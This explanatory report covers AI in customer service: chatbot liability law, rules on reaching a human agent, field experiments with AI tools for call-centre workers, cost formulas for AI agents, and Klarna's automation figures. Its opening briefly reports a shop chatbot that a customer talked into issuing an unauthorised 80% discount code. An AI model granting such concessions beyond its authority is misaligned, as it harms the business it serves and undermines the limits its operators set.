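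*The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a harder case, in which a customer talked a shop's chatbot into an 80% discount. The chatbot issued a coupon code that the ordering system did not accept. The customer then paid a deposit on a large order and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. Moffatt had no reason to doubt what he was told, but a customer who haggles a chatbot down to a fifth of the price may find it harder to argue that they reasonably believed it had authority to agree.

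The idea that companies answer for their machines dates back to at least 1972, when an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy its computer had renewed, a case cited by McCarthy Tétrault. But as of June 2026, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) had found no American decision like the ones in Canada and Germany. In California, a law passed in 2025, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

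### The right to reach a person

Unlike these rules, Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service requires companies to put customers through to a person on request, and bars companies from relying on automated answers alone. It applies to providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecoms, and to large companies in other industries. Under the law, companies should also answer 95% of calls within three minutes and resolve complaints within 15 working days. It took effect in December 2025, but its main duties start to apply at the end of December 2026, to give companies time to adapt.

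The EU's AI Act does not give customers a right to speak to a human, although the trade press sometimes claims it does. Article 50 requires the makers of systems that talk to people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, but the overseer works for the organisation using the system and need not talk to the customer. An ordinary customer service chatbot is not on the high-risk list.

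Two other EU laws give people a limited right to human involvement. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for human intervention in certain fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A chatbot's explanation of a phone bill would rarely qualify. A 2023 directive on financial services sold at a distance, which member states had to apply from June 2026, lets customers ask for a person when the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. This right mainly covers the period before the customer signs the contract, so it is of limited use to someone disputing a charge later.

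The Digital Fairness Act, a planned reform of EU consumer law that the European Commission scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, could create a wider right. The ideas under discussion include access to a person instead of a chatbot. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on the text, which often takes years.

In the United States, the Biden administration announced in August 2024 that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would draft a rule letting bank customers reach a person by pressing a single button. The bureau had not issued one when the administration left office in January 2025. In July 2025, Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act. The bill would make companies disclose their use of AI and the location of their call-centre workers, and transfer customers to a person in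 the United States on request. Employers moving a call centre abroad would have to give the government 120 days' notice and could lose access to federal grants and loans. Unless Congress passes the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Costs, waiting times and missing evidence

Businesses object that such rules would force them to hire more staff or make everyone wait longer. The call centre in the earlier staffing example needed about 51 people once software took half its calls. If one in five customers using the software asked for a person, the centre would need about 61. Without the extra staff, calls would arrive faster than workers could answer them, and about one caller in ten would have to give up.

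A limit on waiting times is also harder for small centres to meet. Suppose calls last five minutes and workers are busy 95% of the time. Under the Erlang C queueing formula, only 2–3% of callers to a centre with 100 workers would wait more than three minutes, well within Spain's limit. At a centre with ten workers, about 60% would wait that long, and the centre would need 13 workers to meet the limit with the same calls.

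Without a limit on waiting times, however, a company could meet a duty to let customers speak to a person by putting them in an hour-long queue. The extra demand for staff might also be smaller than businesses fear. Some customers who ask for a person would have rung again anyway, and Gartner's survey suggests that others would be more willing to try a chatbot if they knew they could switch to a person.

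There is little evidence to settle the argument. Spanish companies are still adapting, so it is too early to know how many customers will ask for a person, how long they will wait, or whether their problems will get solved. Complaints to regulators are not a sufficient measure, because they leave out people who give up without complaining. A useful evaluation would compare repeat contacts and waiting times before and after the rules took effect, ideally using similar companies that the law does not cover as a control group. It should also record what the person on the phone was allowed to do.

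## AI tools that help call-centre workers

Many call-centre workers now use AI tools that suggest replies, so a customer who insists on reaching a person may still be dealing partly with AI. Several large experiments have measured how much these tools help, and newcomers gain far more than experienced staff.

### What the tool does and what the worker decides

A tool that suggests replies to support workers has to follow the whole conversation, because the right answer can depend on something the customer said earlier. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) gives the example of a small-business owner who tells a support chat that she can't track her employees' hours during business trips. If she has the premium version of the software, the feature should work, so the worker has to find the fault. The standard version doesn't include the feature, so she would need to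 upgrade. If she mentioned earlier that she has the premium version, the tool can take that into account, suggest a reply and link to the right page of the technical documentation.

Only the worker sees the suggestion, and they can send, edit or ignore it. They have to judge whether the diagnosis is right and decide what to offer within the company's rules. In that study, workers followed 38% of suggestions on average. The tool made no suggestion in 30–40% of chats, partly because it had too few examples of some problems.

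To help with phone calls, the software first has to transcribe them. Qin, Liu and colleagues interviewed 13 workers at a Chinese power company's call centre for *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025). The transcript appeared about a second after the customer spoke, so workers could scroll back to find an address instead of asking for it again. One worker whose headset failed during a call read the customer's words on the screen and carried on.

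The same tool also created work. It split phone numbers into pieces, struggled with Cantonese and strong accents, and sometimes stopped transcribing 10 or 15 minutes into a half-hour call. Its draft notes were wordy and did not use the company's standard terms, so correcting them could take longer than typing a sentence or two from scratch. Most workers ignored its alerts about customers' emotions, and one thought the alerts simply reacted to loud voices. The interviews can't show whether the tool saved time overall. Several of the researchers work for the power company.

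### The study of 5,172 workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a large American company that sells business software to small firms. Its support workers, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions in chats that last about 40 minutes. The developers of the AI tool that assists these workers built it on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. They trained it further on the company's past chats, with labels showing which had gone well and which came from top performers.

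The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Only two people gave the training, in small groups, and the company had bought a limited number of licences. Managers also avoided training a whole team at once, so that customers would not have to wait. As a result, people on the same team got the tool in different months, and some never got it. Of the 5,172 workers in the data, 1,636 used it during the study.

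Workers with the tool resolved 2.5 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never had it. This comparison flatters the tool, because the first group had already managed 2.0 before they got it. The researchers therefore compared changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. In simplified form, they estimated:

issues resolved per hour = worker's usual level + effect of the month + effect of experience + β × tool (1 with it, 0 without)

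The first three terms account for lasting differences between workers, busy periods such as tax season, and how much new recruits normally improve. The remaining effect, β, was 0.30 issues an hour, a 15% increase on the earlier average of 1.97. Without the adjustments for individual workers and their experience, the estimated increase would have been 24%.

The method works only if both groups' performance would have changed in the same way without the tool. Managers chose who got it first, and might have picked people who were about to improve anyway. But the results were similar for 22 workers who had received the tool in a small randomised pilot, although the researchers could not identify the pilot's control group and so compared these workers with other colleagues. They also repeated the main analysis using the date when each worker's team first got the tool, which was less likely to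 depend on any one person's performance. This produced a larger effect, of 0.55 issues an hour.

Nearly all of the gain came from speed, because:

issues resolved per hour = chats per hour × resolution rate

Before they had the AI tool, workers handled 2.4 chats an hour and resolved 82% of them, or about two an hour. With it, they handled 15% more chats an hour, partly because chats were almost four minutes shorter and partly because workers could manage more at once. The resolution rate rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction did not change.

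### Who gained and what they learned

With the tool, the least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more issues an hour. The most skilled fifth handled slightly more chats but resolved a slightly smaller share of them, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. The pattern was similar for experience, with newer workers gaining more. New workers with the tool reached 2.5 issues an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months.

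Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passed on the best workers' methods to everyone else. After workers started using it, the messages of less skilled workers became more like those of highly skilled ones. The best workers already used these methods, so they had little to learn from the tool, and they may have accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written something better. This could eventually make the tool worse, because later versions are trained on the best workers' chats, although the researchers saw no decline during the study.

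The tool helped most with moderately rare problems. Half of all chats were about payroll and tax or access to accounts, and the tool made these about 10% shorter. Chats on fairly uncommon topics became 14% shorter, and those on the rarest topics 11%. Even new workers can handle common problems such as password resets, and the tool has few examples of the rarest ones. It has enough examples of moderately rare problems to be useful to workers, who often haven't handled many of them.

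Workers kept some of the improvement when software outages made the tool unavailable. Those who had had it for only a month were not much faster during outages than before they got it, but after three months they were clearly faster. Only workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement, so they may have learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. Outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

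The work also became more pleasant in some ways. Customers wrote more positively, and their requests for a manager fell by about a quarter, from around 6% of chats. The share of workers who left in their first six months was about ten percentage points lower than the usual 25%. The company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay, so the evidence on departures is weaker than the evidence on productivity.

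Current models are far more capable than GPT-3, so a newer tool would probably give better advice on rare problems and might help experienced staff more. But a model that good could also answer many of the chats itself, which would change the worker's job much more than better suggestions would.

### Later experiments

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested a newer tool at Alibaba several months before the company's trial of supervised AI agents. In January and February 2024, Alibaba gave the tool to a random 2,895 of 5,940 workers, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. The tool suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution.

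The average gains were tiny. Workers with the tool identified the problem 8% faster, which saved about three seconds, and their chats were 1.1% shorter, or about five seconds. Ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. One reason is that workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. The researchers estimated the effect of actually using them by dividing:

effect of use = effect of having the tool ÷ increase in use

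Dividing 0.042 by 0.23 gives about 0.18 points for ratings, and the same method gives chats that are 4% shorter. The time saving is still smaller than at the software company, probably because Alibaba's chats lasted under eight minutes and followed set procedures, so there was less to diagnose.

The tool did not help workers solve more problems. In 38% of chats, the customer came back about the same issue within three days, and access to the tool changed that share by less than half a percentage point in either direction. Alibaba had not changed what workers were allowed to offer, so those who diagnosed a problem faster could still offer only the same solutions.

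As at the software company, the weakest workers gained most. Ni and colleagues estimate that access raised ratings by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth and lowered them by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because some workers with poor ratings in the first month were unlucky and would have recovered anyway. Yet the 0.81 estimate attributes roughly all of the group's rise, from 2.18 to 2.98, to access. Good luck among the top fifth would similarly exaggerate their decline.

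Other signs also suggest that the tool hindered the best workers. Their customers were slightly more likely to come back within three days, with most of the increase occurring within ten minutes of the chat. These workers also replied more slowly in the later stages of a chat and apparently spent more time in other chats. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool encouraged them to handle more conversations at once and that they lost track of what was being said. Managers who looked only at the average could miss this.

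AI can also help workers who never use it. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studied a European financial company whose trainers meet each call-centre worker about every two weeks. Trainers used to pick three calls to discuss, which trainers and workers often found unrepresentative. In 2023, software began to give some trainers data on every call, including its topic, time on hold and the worker's use of filler words. The software was not a generative language model, and the workers had no direct access to it.

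Calls became about 60 seconds, or 9%, shorter, almost the same reduction as at the software company. Workers with up to four months' experience improved by 17%, partly because they put customers on hold less while looking for answers. More experienced workers improved by 7%, apparently by speaking more concisely. Customer satisfaction may have risen slightly, though customers rated only 7% of calls.

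This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Alibaba. The company introduced the system to whole teams, and there were only five teams, so anything else that happened to a team could look like an effect of AI. The comparison team also had all the most experienced workers. Adjusting for experience cut the estimated saving from 92 seconds to 60.

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ni and colleagues | Fouarge and colleagues |
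|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI provided | Suggested replies and documents | Suggested diagnoses and solutions | Data on every call, for trainers |
| Length of contact | 8.5% shorter | 1.1% shorter | 9% shorter |
| Problems solved | Resolution rate +1.3 points (could be chance) | No change in repeat contacts | Not measured |
| Newest or weakest workers | 36% more issues an hour | Ratings +0.81 (probably too high) | Calls 17% shorter |
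| Best or more experienced workers | Slightly lower quality | Lower ratings, more repeat contacts | Calls 7% shorter |

The field experiment at the subscription company fits the same pattern. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the tool would cut a brand-new worker's response time by about 70%, and having it was equivalent to nearly five months of experience.

### What employers can do with the time

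A 15% gain can lead to fewer workers, more answered calls or lower skill requirements. The number of hours a call centre needs is:

hours needed = issues to resolve ÷ issues resolved per hour

If a call centre handles 10,000 issues a week and each worker resolves two an hour, it needs 5,000 hours of work. If each worker resolves 2.3 an hour, it needs about 4,350 hours, or 13% less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a similar rough figure of 12% for the company they studied.

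The hours stay at 5,000 if the number of issues also rises by 15%. That is plausible for an organisation that has been turning callers away, as the British tax authority did. Shorter queues may also attract customers who used to put up with a problem rather than wait. But better service doesn't cause more billing errors, so most centres that already answer nearly all their calls would probably need fewer hours.

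At the European financial company, shorter calls did not increase the average number of calls per worker, because that depends on how many customers ring. Workers could take more calls at busy times and had more time for emails and paperwork at quiet times. Gartner (2026) found that 85% of customer service leaders were expanding workers' responsibilities as AI reduced the number of customer contacts.

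A company could also use the tool to hire less experienced people. If newcomers match their colleagues after two months, experience is worth less to an employer, who may then pay less for it. The tool improved the English of workers in the Philippines more than that of workers in the United States, which could make it easier to move calls abroad. But a company that keeps more of its recruits saves on training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that replacing a worker costs $10,000–20,000.

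Workers may not keep much of the gain. Managers at the software company said bonuses made up about 20–40% of a typical worker's pay and usually depended on speed and resolution targets. They thought the tool had probably raised bonuses, but said companies commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them. The study had no pay data to check this.

### Harder calls and fewer chances to learn

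Assistance tools help new workers with whatever call comes next, but AI agents can make their work harder by taking the calls they could have handled without help. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, describes an experiment in which a chatbot filtered out uninterested customers before sales workers spoke to the rest. Skilled workers gained most, while less skilled workers became slower because they were left with the difficult cases.

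A call centre can use both a chatbot for customers and an assistance tool for workers. Alibaba's customers had to go through a simple chatbot before reaching a worker, and the assistance tool still helped the weaker newcomers. But a current AI agent would handle many more of the easy requests, so recruits might have to learn from billing disputes without having dealt with many ordinary bills. A company could keep some simple calls for new staff, but it would then automate fewer of them.

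Harder calls also make old targets unrealistic. Suppose half of a worker's calls take three minutes and half take 12. The average call takes seven and a half minutes, so a worker who is always on a call handles eight an hour. If software takes all the short calls, the same worker can handle only five an hour while working just as fast. Sean O'Brady, who studies call-centre work at McMaster University in Canada, described more complex calls and angrier callers in an interview with the university's DeGroote School of Business.

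A South Korean survey reported in *S. Korea* (Lee, 2026) found similar problems. Of the call-centre workers surveyed, 63.1% had received complaints about their employer's AI systems, and the average number of complaints a day rose from 8.55 to 10.08. Some workers also reported extra work after calls. Surveys like this can't show how many complaints would have come in without AI, but they record complaints and extra work that the experiments on speed mostly leave out.

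Workers' mood depended on whether they could use the AI tool all the time. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas asked staff at an American meal-delivery company to rate their mood at the end of each day. Those who only worked on chat felt better once they had the tool, by a surprisingly large two points or so on a seven-point scale. Those who also answered phone calls or emails, where the tool wasn't available, felt worse on average. The tool also made very good days less likely. In interviews, workers said they found solving customers' problems rewarding, and they may lose some of that satisfaction if the job becomes clicking on suggestions.

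### Monitoring

An assistance tool can also record whether workers use its suggestions, adding to the automatic checks on their calls. Close monitoring was common in call centres long before language models. For *Making call center jobs better*, Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) surveyed 2,100 unionised American call-centre workers. Workers reported less stress when managers used monitoring to develop their skills than when managers used it for discipline. The survey can't establish that the use of monitoring caused the difference, since a badly run centre may have both harsh discipline and other sources of stress.

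In 2023 the Communications Workers of America, a union, surveyed nearly 3,000 of its call-centre members about AI. Most said that AI tools had sped up their work, increased monitoring and stress, and made them less satisfied with their jobs. They also thought the tools had not improved customer service. The union campaigns for limits on AI at work, and its members may differ from other call-centre workers, particularly those abroad.

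These answers seem to contradict the lower turnover at the software company, but they partly concern different products. Some tools suggest replies, which can save workers effort, while others score workers automatically, which can cost them a bonus. Ameenah Salaam, who presented the survey in a statement for the US Senate, said most respondents linked automated feedback tools to greater stress, but that not every type of AI tool had negative results.

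How managers use the scores also matters. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* found that workers who received automated feedback as coaching could put it in context and adopt the suggestions that made sense. When managers used similar scores directly in performance reviews, that context was often missing. The European financial company used its data for coaching, and workers there generally welcomed it, partly because the data covered all their calls instead of three.

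Unions have negotiated some limits on monitoring. Teleperformance, one of the largest outsourcing providers, reached an agreement on surveillance with a union federation after being accused of trying to monitor people working from home, according to OPB's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026). O'Brady mentions contracts that restrict discipline based on performance data, and one that bans managers from tracking calls through keyword searches.

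## What automation saves and what it costs

An AI agent that keeps half of all contacts from reaching call-centre workers usually saves much less than half of the call centre's costs. The company pays for every conversation the AI agent attempts, some customers contact the company again, and the contacts left for workers take longer than average. Most of the large savings that companies have announced are their own estimates, and few companies explain how they calculated them.

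### The cost per problem

Suppose every customer has to start with the AI agent. The average cost of dealing with one problem is then:

cost per problem = a + h(1 + u)[1 − c(1 − f)]

- *a* is the cost of one attempt by the AI agent.
- *h* is what a problem cost on average when workers dealt with all of them.
- *u* is the extra cost of the harder problems that remain, as a share of *h*.
- *c* is the containment rate.
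- *f* is the share of contained contacts that come back and reach a person.

The part in square brackets is the share of problems that end up with a worker. If the AI agent contains 50% of contacts and a fifth of those customers come back, it has resolved 40% of problems, and workers deal with the other 60%.

Take a call centre with 100,000 problems a month that used to cost $6 each, or $600,000 in total. The figures are illustrative, though $6 is close to what a parcel-tracking call cost the US Postal Service. Suppose also that each attempt by the AI agent costs $1 and the remaining problems cost 20% more than the old average:

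$1 + $6 × 1.2 × 0.6 = $5.32

The monthly cost falls by 11%, to $532,000. A manager who looked only at the containment rate might have expected to save $300,000.

| | Effect | Saving so far |
|---|---|---|
| Workers no longer take 50,000 contacts at $6 each | +$300,000 | $300,000 |
| The AI agent attempts 100,000 contacts at $1 each | −$100,000 | $200,000 |
| 10,000 customers come back and reach a worker | −$60,000 | $140,000 |
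| The 60,000 problems that workers handle cost $1.20 more each | −$72,000 | $68,000 |

A better and cheaper AI agent reduces the monthly cost by 39%, to $365,000, if each attempt costs $0.50, only 5% of contained contacts come back and the remaining problems cost no more to handle than before. The containment rate is 50% in both this case and the previous one, so it is a poor guide to the saving.

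The assumption that the remaining problems cost no more than before is the least realistic part of the better case. In the first example, the average cost of the problems left to workers rises even if workers are as fast as before, because the AI agent has taken the cheaper ones. If the remaining 60% cost $7.20 each and the old average was $6, the 40% that the AI agent settled must have cost $4.20 each when workers handled them. The saving is therefore 40,000 × $4.20, or $168,000, minus $100,000 for the AI agent, which leaves $68,000. The value of *u* would be zero only if the problems the AI agent settled were as long and complicated as the ones it passed on.

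The effect can wipe out the saving. In the earlier example, half the centre's calls take three minutes and half take 12, so if the average call costs $6, a short one costs $2.40. An AI agent that settled every short call would save $120,000 a month in workers' time but cost $100,000, because customers with long calls have to go through it too. If a fifth of the customers with short calls came back, the company would lose $4,000 a month.

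That company would do better to sort the calls first and send only the short ones to the AI agent. If no customers called back, it would save $70,000 a month instead of $20,000. Sorting the calls requires software that can predict from the customer's first sentence or two whether a call will be short.

Handovers can raise costs further by making some chats longer, as happened on Taobao. Customers who come back may also have to start with the AI agent again, which would add $10,000 a month in the first example.

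### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the running cost of each contact. Clark points out in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* that companies also pay for the software that coordinates the models and tools, for retrieving the right documents, and for controls on what the system may do. Companies also have to connect the AI agent to their order and billing systems, update its instructions when a policy changes, and retest it when the supplier replaces the language model.

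Suppose set-up costs $1 million and upkeep costs $20,000 a month. The company would recover its money in 21 months in the first example and in less than five months in the better case.

This calculation also leaves out wrong refunds. If the AI agent pays out $50 by mistake in 1% of the 40,000 problems it settles each month, the company loses $20,000, almost a third of its monthly saving. Workers make such mistakes too, so only the difference between the two error rates affects the saving.

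Customers who give up are harder to account for, because the formula counts their problems as resolved. If 800 of the 40,000 leave for a competitor, and each would have brought in $100 of profit, the company loses $80,000, more than it saved that month. That loss appears in the sales figures instead of the call centre's budget.

The saving also depends on how the company pays for its workers. A company that buys hours from an outsourcing provider can buy fewer, within the terms of its contract. One with its own staff saves nothing on wages until it schedules fewer hours, usually by not replacing people who leave. Until then, its workers are less busy, which may improve the service.

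### Preventing contacts instead

The same call centre could try to prevent contacts. If 30% of them are failure demand and the company prevents half of those, contacts fall to 85,000 and the cost falls to $510,000. This saves 15%, which is more than the AI agent saves in the first example but much less than in the better case.

The saving of $90,000 a month doesn't include the cost of the repair, which might mean rewriting a confusing letter or replacing a billing system. It would pay for a $1 million repair in about 11 months. The saving may be larger than 15%, because a complaint about a wrong bill usually takes longer than an average call. If the prevented contacts would have cost $7.20 each, the company saves 18%.

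A company can do both, which would bring the monthly cost to about $452,000 (85,000 problems at $5.32 each), a quarter less than at the start.

But a cheap AI agent also makes repairs look less worthwhile. The broken link between the sales and billing systems in the earlier example caused 50 wrong bills and 150 contacts a month, which cost $900 at $6 each. If fixing the link costs $10,000, the repair pays for itself in 11 months. If an AI agent that can issue credits settled each case at the first contact for $1, the contacts would cost only $50 a month, and the repair would take almost 17 years to pay for itself. A company that judges repairs only by what they save the call centre would leave the link broken, and customers who didn't notice the error would keep overpaying.

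### Paying per resolution

Some suppliers of AI agents charge for every conversation, including those the agent fails to resolve, while others charge only for each resolution. Intercom charged $0.99 per resolution when it launched Fin in 2023. Salesforce launched Agentforce the following year at $2 per conversation. If the AI agent resolves 40% of conversations, a company paying $2 for each one pays $5 per resolution, about five times Fin's price.

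The formula uses a price per attempt, so a company that pays per resolution multiplies that price by the share of problems the supplier counts as resolved. In the first example, $1 per attempt works out to $2.50 per problem that the AI agent settles for good.

The bill therefore depends on how the contract defines a resolution. A contract may count every contained conversation as resolved. At $3 per resolution, the company in the example would then pay $150,000 for 50,000 contained contacts, and also pay workers to deal with the 10,000 that came back. It would save only $18,000, or 3%. If the supplier charged only for the 40,000 problems that stayed settled, the company would save $48,000, or 8%.

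A company could ask the supplier to agree to refund the fee if the customer gets in touch about the same problem within, say, 30 days through any channel. Even then, a supplier paid per resolution earns more when more customers have simple problems, so it has no financial reason to tell the company that a confusing letter is causing thousands of them.

Gartner (2026) expects generative AI to cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, which would be more than many consumer businesses pay per resolution for offshore workers. It expects this because data centres are becoming more expensive, suppliers that have sold below cost to win customers will need to make a profit, and companies are giving AI agents more complicated tasks. Those tasks require specialist setup and use more tokens, the small pieces of text for which developers usually pay when they use language models.

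Whether $3 per settled problem is expensive depends on what workers would have cost. In the example, these problems used to cost $4.20 each, so the company would still save a little. With offshore workers at half the price, they would have cost $2.10 each, and automation would raise the total by 12%, from $300,000 to $336,000.

Gartner's forecast could easily be wrong. Models of a given quality have tended to become cheaper, and competition may stop suppliers from raising prices. A company can also use a cheap model for order status and an expensive one only for disputes. Gartner's argument is more convincing for complicated requests than for password resets, because an AI agent may have to read many documents and call several tools to answer a complicated request.

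Gartner also predicts that new rules on AI will increase the number of contacts handled by people by 30% by 2028. In the first example, that would send another 18,000 problems a month to workers. If these were simple problems at $4.20 each, the total cost would reach about $608,000, slightly more than before the company introduced AI. That total depends heavily on whether those customers would still have to try the AI agent first.

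Patrick Quinlan, a Gartner analyst quoted by Customer Experience Dive, called full automation "prohibitively expensive for most organizations" and said a return on the investment was far from guaranteed. A company can instead automate only the requests where an AI agent costs clearly less than a worker, even after counting the cost of the agent's failures.

### Klarna's 2024 announcement

Klarna, a Swedish company best known for letting shoppers pay later, has published more figures about its savings than most. In February 2024 it launched an AI assistant built with OpenAI, and soon announced that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time workers. Klarna had good reason to look efficient. According to Fortune (2024), it was in talks with banks at the time about selling shares to the public, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had told Sam Altman that he wanted Klarna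 to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig".

Siemiatkowski explained the figures in a CBS News interview, *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. Klarna used customer service workers from outsourcing providers rather than employing them itself. It had needed about 3,000 of them on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. The assistant handled two-thirds of customer service chats, in 35 languages. He said customers were as satisfied with it as with people, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

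The company also expected to save $40 million in 2024. Siemiatkowski described this as the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its suppliers that year and what it now expected to spend. The calculation has no comparison group, so if Klarna had budgeted too much, some of the $40 million would have been left over without any AI. He did not say whether he had subtracted the cost of the assistant.

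The other figures are also hard to interpret. Klarna reported that the average time to resolve a request had fallen from 11 minutes to two. Software replies instantly and probably received the easier requests, so the nine-minute difference is not the time a worker would have saved on each chat. Easier requests would also lead to fewer repeat contacts, whoever answered them.

### What Klarna's accounts show

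Klarna reported a saving close to the forecast in the filing for its 2025 share sale. According to The Information, the assistant had done the work of more than 800 full-time workers and saved $39 million in 2024. The publication called the savings "pitifully small" for a company that had talked so much about AI.

According to the accounts in the same filing, Klarna spent $287 million on customer service and operations in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. As Fintech Takes pointed out, spending fell by $47 million in 2023, the year before Klarna launched the assistant, and by only $37 million in 2024, the year it went live. The assistant can't explain the first fall, and whatever did could have kept reducing costs in 2024. AI may also have contributed to the 2023 fall, because Klarna's workers already had an assistance tool before the launch.

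Customers' purchases through Klarna grew by 27% between 2022 and 2024, so the company probably received more questions. The AI assistant may therefore have prevented a rise in customer service costs, a saving that would not appear in the accounts.

If Klarna's estimate is right, the department would have cost $242 million in 2024 without the assistant, so the assistant saved 16%. That is far less than the share of chats it handled, which was two-thirds, because the spending also covers operations other than chat and workers still answered the remaining chats, which were presumably harder.

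The assistant's workload suggests that many of its requests were simple. In 2025 it handled about 1.3 million a month, which Siemiatkowski equated with the work of 800 people, according to OODA Loop. Each person would have handled about 1,600 requests a month, or roughly ten an hour. If the volume was similar in 2024, the $39 million works out at between $2.50 and $3 per request. These calculations are rough, but they fit the formula, in which the contacts that AI takes cost less than the average.

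### Klarna starts hiring again

In 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg, in an interview reported by Finextra, that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He said the company would now invest in human support. In September he said in Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) that Klarna had "over indexed" on savings and had spent six months correcting this.

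Klarna began to test what Siemiatkowski called an Uber-type arrangement, in which people do customer service work remotely when it suits them. Some are keen Klarna customers who already know the product, according to Customer Experience Dive. In the same article, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had laid nobody off because of the assistant but had stopped using some outsourced workers. Those workers' jobs then depended on whether their employers had other clients who needed them.

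Klarna was also giving the assistant more work at the time, although press reports often present the hiring as a retreat from AI. For example, the assistant could now tell customers why Klarna had refused them a service, which it could not do at launch. Klarna hired the new workers to handle more demanding conversations that it had previously outsourced. In terms of the formula, it had decided to spend more on the problems that remained. It did not publish figures showing how far quality had fallen or whether the new workers improved it.

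In November, Klarna (2025) told investors that the assistant was now doing the work of 853 full-time workers, with "a saving of 60 million". Klarna stated neither the period nor the method. If $60 million is the saving for one year, it is about $70,000 per full-time job, compared with at most $49,000 in the figures for 2024. If it is the total since the launch, the assistant had saved only $21 million so far in 2025, well below its pace the year before. In either case, the calculation or the value of the work must have changed.

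Klarna was also changing its products. It told investors that it examined about 5,000 customer interactions a week and made about 20 improvements a week based on what it found. Some of these changes may have reduced how often customers needed help, and anyone who simply compared customer service costs over time would attribute the resulting savings to the AI assistant.

Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported that Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. According to CX Foundation (2026), Siemiatkowski again acknowledged in a podcast that the company had focused too much on cost, and Klarna had by then deleted the 2024 press release.

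### Klarna's costs in 2026

Klarna's customer service and operations costs have since started to rise again. Its *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports costs of $58 million for the three months to June, up from $51 million a year earlier. Costs for the first half of the year were $112 million, compared with $102 million in the first half of 2025 and an average of just over $101 million per half-year in 2024.

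Klarna also grew during this time, so the total needs adjusting.

| | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service and operations | $51 million | $58 million | +14% |
| The same, without share-based pay | $48 million | $57 million | +18% |
| Customers' purchases | $31.2 billion | $36.6 billion | +18% |
| Active customers | 111 million | 120 million | +8% |
| Cost per $1,000 of purchases | $1.64 | $1.58 | −3% |
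| Cost per active customer | $0.46 | $0.48 | +5% |

Excluding share-based pay, which can vary for reasons unrelated to customer service, the cost grew at the same rate as purchases. The assistant does not seem to have made each purchase much cheaper to support than a year earlier. It may still be saving as much as before, since most of the reduction in cost would have come when Klarna introduced it.

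Klarna's customers may also be asking harder questions. The number of people actively using its payment card rose from 1.3 million to 6.5 million in a year, and card users need help with lost cards, suspicious payments and formal disputes. Klarna may also be paying more for each conversation with a person, as it said it intended to. The accounts don't separate these possible causes, and they give no new figure for what the AI assistant saves.

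Klarna's best-known efficiency figures cover the whole company. Klarna (2026) reported in February that headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022 and operating expenses by 8%, while revenue had doubled. Headcount is a poor measure of changes in customer service, because most of the workers the assistant replaced were never on Klarna's payroll.

Klarna told investors in 2025 that its headcount had fallen by 47%, but that average pay per employee had risen from $126,000 to $232,000 because it had promised staff a share of the gains. If both figures cover the same period, total pay fell by only about 2%. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, expects the number of employees to fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 as people leave, according to Fortune (2026).

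### Targets of the outsourcing providers

The money Klarna saved was revenue its suppliers lost. Outsourcing providers therefore face a difficult choice, because AI can reduce their wage costs but also what clients will pay them.

TP, formerly Teleperformance, aims to save €150–170 million a year through a programme of AI and cost reduction, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. The target includes other cuts besides AI, so meeting it would not show how much AI saved. If clients demand lower prices in return, TP could reach its target without becoming more profitable.

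The chief executive of TaskUs, another large outsourcing provider, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25–50%. If an AI agent costs $1 per attempt and the remaining problems cost 20% more than the old average, the formula implies that the agent would have to settle 51% of all problems for good to save 25%, and 72% to save 50%. At 72%, the remaining problems would probably cost more than an extra 20%, because workers would see only the hardest quarter or so.

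A company whose contacts are mostly order status requests might achieve such savings, but one whose customers mostly ring about wrong bills probably would not. TaskUs has an interest in persuading clients that it can deliver these savings, but also in not understating how much of its workers' time those clients will need.

### Savings with and without a comparison group

The size of a reported saving depends heavily on what the company compares it with.

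| Claim | Saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent at Alibaba, supervised by workers | Chats 3% shorter overall | Randomly chosen workers without it |
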